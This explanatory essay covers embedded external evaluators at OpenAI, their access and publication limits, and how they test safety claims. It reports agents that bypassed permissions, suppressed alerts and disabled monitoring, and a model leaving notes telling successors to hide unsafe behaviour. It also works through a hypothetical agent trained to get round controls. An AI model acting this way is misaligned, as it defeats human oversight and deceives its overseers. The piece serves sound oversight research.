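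METR had access to internal information from several companies before anyone made a pledge. For its frontier risk report of May 2026, the four participating companies gave METR the raw chains of thought of their internal models and a wide range of unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR first wrote each company a private report, then wrote its public report after the companies had approved the non-public information it could disclose.

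To judge whether agents could start a rogue deployment, METR needed access to both the models and unpublished information. Testing the models helped show whether agents had the skill. Their opportunity depended on permissions and monitoring, which METR could learn about only from the companies or by trying to bypass their defences.

The report covered February and March and appeared on 19 May, after the trouble in OpenAI's training runs had begun. A periodic report can't alert anyone to what is happening in a training run that week, but an evaluator who stays in the building might.

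Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

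Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, the two researchers found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. The agent at Alder did something much like this. Two people found these problems in three weeks, so even a small embedded team can be useful. But they were studying the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

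### The pledges and the agreements

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as a commitment to give evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

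Besides METR, Anthropic chose Faculty, a British AI company that works for profit.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. OpenAI wants the first assessments to focus on models in training and internal use, and will base each assessor's access on what the evaluation needs. Transluce, one of the four firms, details the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

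| Evaluator | Question | Stage | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people, four months | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Training, testing and internal use | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data and records; approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
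| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards? | Testing after post-training | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many records and safety case documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| METR: two assessments, the second agreed in outline | Did a model misbehave in ways that OpenAI's tests and monitoring missed? How good is the monitoring? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
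| Goodfire | What do a model's internal calculations show about how training is going? | Training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Some findings as the work proceeds, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's pilot is by far the largest of those with a stated size. It has six people for four months, which is more than 15 times the working time that METR and Redwood had in the summer. METR may have the most freedom within its subject, because it can set its own priorities for the training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

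Goodfire's role is different because it will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could well make models safer, but the other three are better placed to judge OpenAI independently.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

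Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, any requests OpenAI refused, and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

The strictest limits concern conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the evaluators has access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

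The rule about unapproved staff could do the most damage. Suppose an engineer at Alder realizes that repairing his data job must have required a permission the agent didn't have. If he mentions it to an assessor over lunch, she has to tell the company before asking him what he saw. He might reasonably decide to say nothing, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly.

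OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

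Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners but thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right. A short pilot with narrow access is a sensible way to begin, and it would have attracted much less criticism if Altman had promised only that.

### Who decides what the public learns?

After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary. According to Reuters, OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. The evaluators expected later evaluations to be more open. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that AI companies worried that evaluators' staff might take secrets to rivals.

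The November terms are better in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo's agreement also rules out redactions requested simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a finding, so readers may have to accept a serious accusation or a reassuring conclusion on trust.

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns by talking to people only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule fairly protects the company from gossip. But the best evidence about how managers handled a warning often comes from the people who were there, and Apollo can't publish their accounts without the company's agreement or a written record.

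Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to learn about. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the executives will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure and has no duty to tell a regulator.

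### How an assessor tests a safety claim

Apollo Research proposes that a developer state what it believes about its model's safety and that assessors try to verify or disprove it. Apollo doesn't plan an open-ended search for problems at OpenAI. Testing the developer's claims gives assessors a defensible reason to ask for particular records, and the developer can't answer with general assurances.

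Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims, all about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways people align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
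- People would detect any reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI has published evidence relevant to the claim about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor would want to know whether the rewards had encouraged this. In its pilot, Apollo will have access to code, data and reinforcement learning records, including the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to question checkpoints.

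In a hypothetical assessment with invented figures, Alder claims that training never gave its agent an incentive to get around the company's controls. Alder and the assessors agree that the claim covers eight weeks of reinforcement learning, which produced records of two million attempts at 1,500 tasks.

The assessors use software to flag attempts in which the agent may have changed a permission or switched off a check. They read all 900 flagged attempts and find 120 real cases, all from the same three tasks. In those tasks, the agent earned the full reward in 75% of attempts when it got round a control and 40% when it didn't. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the three tasks gave the agent an incentive to get round controls.

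The assessors then test whether the incentive changed the agent. They give checkpoints from the start, middle and end of the run the same 200 simulated repair jobs, each requiring a permission the agent lacks. The early checkpoint gets round the restriction in 2 jobs, the middle one in 5 and the last in 18. Something in training probably caused the increase, but not necessarily the three tasks, so the assessors retrain the middle checkpoint without them. The new version gets round the restriction in 4 jobs, which is good evidence that the tasks caused the increase.

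Finally, the assessors read Alder's records of what staff did at the time. An engineer had reported one of the tasks in the fourth week, and Alder removed that task without looking for others like it. So the claim is false, and they have also found a weakness in how Alder responds to reports. Alder can remove the other two tasks, return to an earlier checkpoint and train again. A tester who received only the final agent might have noticed that it got round permissions, but would not have known why or which checkpoint was safe to return to.

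If the software had flagged nothing, the assessors might read 3,000 records chosen at random in case it had missed something. If they found no cases there either, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 involved getting round a control. Across two million attempts, there could still be nearly 2,000 cases. Even a large sample therefore can't prove that no attempt involved getting round a control, although one clear case would disprove it.

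OpenAI may have difficulty supporting the claim about internal deployment, since it disclosed in October that agents used by its staff had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that disproves the claim depends on whether any agent did so deliberately and whether the assessment covers that model and period. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. A company could therefore pass by making a narrow claim about its best-behaved model. The four claims also leave out theft and deliberate misuse by staff, which would need separate claims.

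The method doesn't remove the ordinary weaknesses of testing either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the test's specific settings. In the Alder example, the 200 simulated jobs only show how the agent behaves in simulations. The training records are better evidence in one way, because they show what the company actually rewarded, regardless of whether the agent suspects it is being watched.

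### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear regulation already requires plant owners to give inspectors employee-like access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps two or more resident inspectors at each power plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the NRC, which can fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down.

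Large American banks have examiners who spend much of their time on one bank. The law lets examiners of national banks examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. OpenAI's assessors have no such powers and depend on a contract. If they find something alarming, they can complain to executives or the board committee and eventually publish what the contract permits.

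Nuclear plants and banks pay most of the cost of their own oversight. Plant owners pay fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and national banks pay assessments to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. But the agencies employ the inspectors and pay their salaries, so a company can't replace an inspector it dislikes. Transluce reduces its dependence on OpenAI by refusing payment, although OpenAI provides the computation and office space. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An evaluator that refuses a company's money also needs someone else to pay for the work.

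An inspector who stays in one place for years may come to see things as the company does. The NRC limits a resident inspector to about seven years at a site, and the lead examiner at a large national bank normally moves on after about five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently examined. AI evaluation has few specialists and a handful of developers that all want to hire them, so a similar waiting period might be more useful there than rotation. Familiarity is not the main worry in the present pilots, because six weeks is barely enough time to learn how the company's systems work.

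Neither industry has solved the problem of capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by a set date but let it run for several weeks longer. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision.

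After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Even supervisors who see a problem may act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

METR felt a milder form of this pressure when it reported on the Hugging Face attack, because it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators. NRC inspectors don't need an invitation, so they at least don't have to worry about being invited back.

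The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank examination reports are confidential, partly because bad news can start a run on a bank. Confidentiality is easier to defend in banking because the regulators who see the reports can order the bank to change. OpenAI's pilots have similar confidentiality, but the evaluators have no power to order anything.

### Ideas and small experiments

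None of the four seems to have published results from these pilots by the start of December, when Transluce was only due to begin. The published findings from METR and Redwood's summer work concern monitoring and agents' permissions. They provide evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in how a company uses its models, but hardly any about whether outsiders can oversee exploratory research.

The November pilots will not reveal much about it either. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it leaves out the smaller experimental runs. Apollo could examine a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, but only if the agreement includes that model. Apollo may also see traces of earlier research in the training data and records, but an idea that never reached a selected model would probably leave none there.

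The pilots' restrictions on conversation matter most for early research. An assessor can query a checkpoint or read a file of rewards without speaking to anyone. But a new idea, such as a design that would hide a model's reasoning, may exist for months only in notes, messages and conversations between researchers. An assessor who has no access to Slack and can talk only to approved staff about agreed models would be unlikely to hear of it. Early research is also where a company has its best reason for secrecy, because an outsider could remember a promising idea and take it to a rival.

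Evaluators with full access would still find ideas hard to judge. An evaluator at Alder who read every message in the first week would have found, among thousands of remarks about code, a colleague's comment that fixing flaws takes much the same skill as exploiting them. She would have had no good reason to object to the experiment. But once later checkpoints began to exploit security flaws, she would have remembered the comment and known which half of the training to examine.
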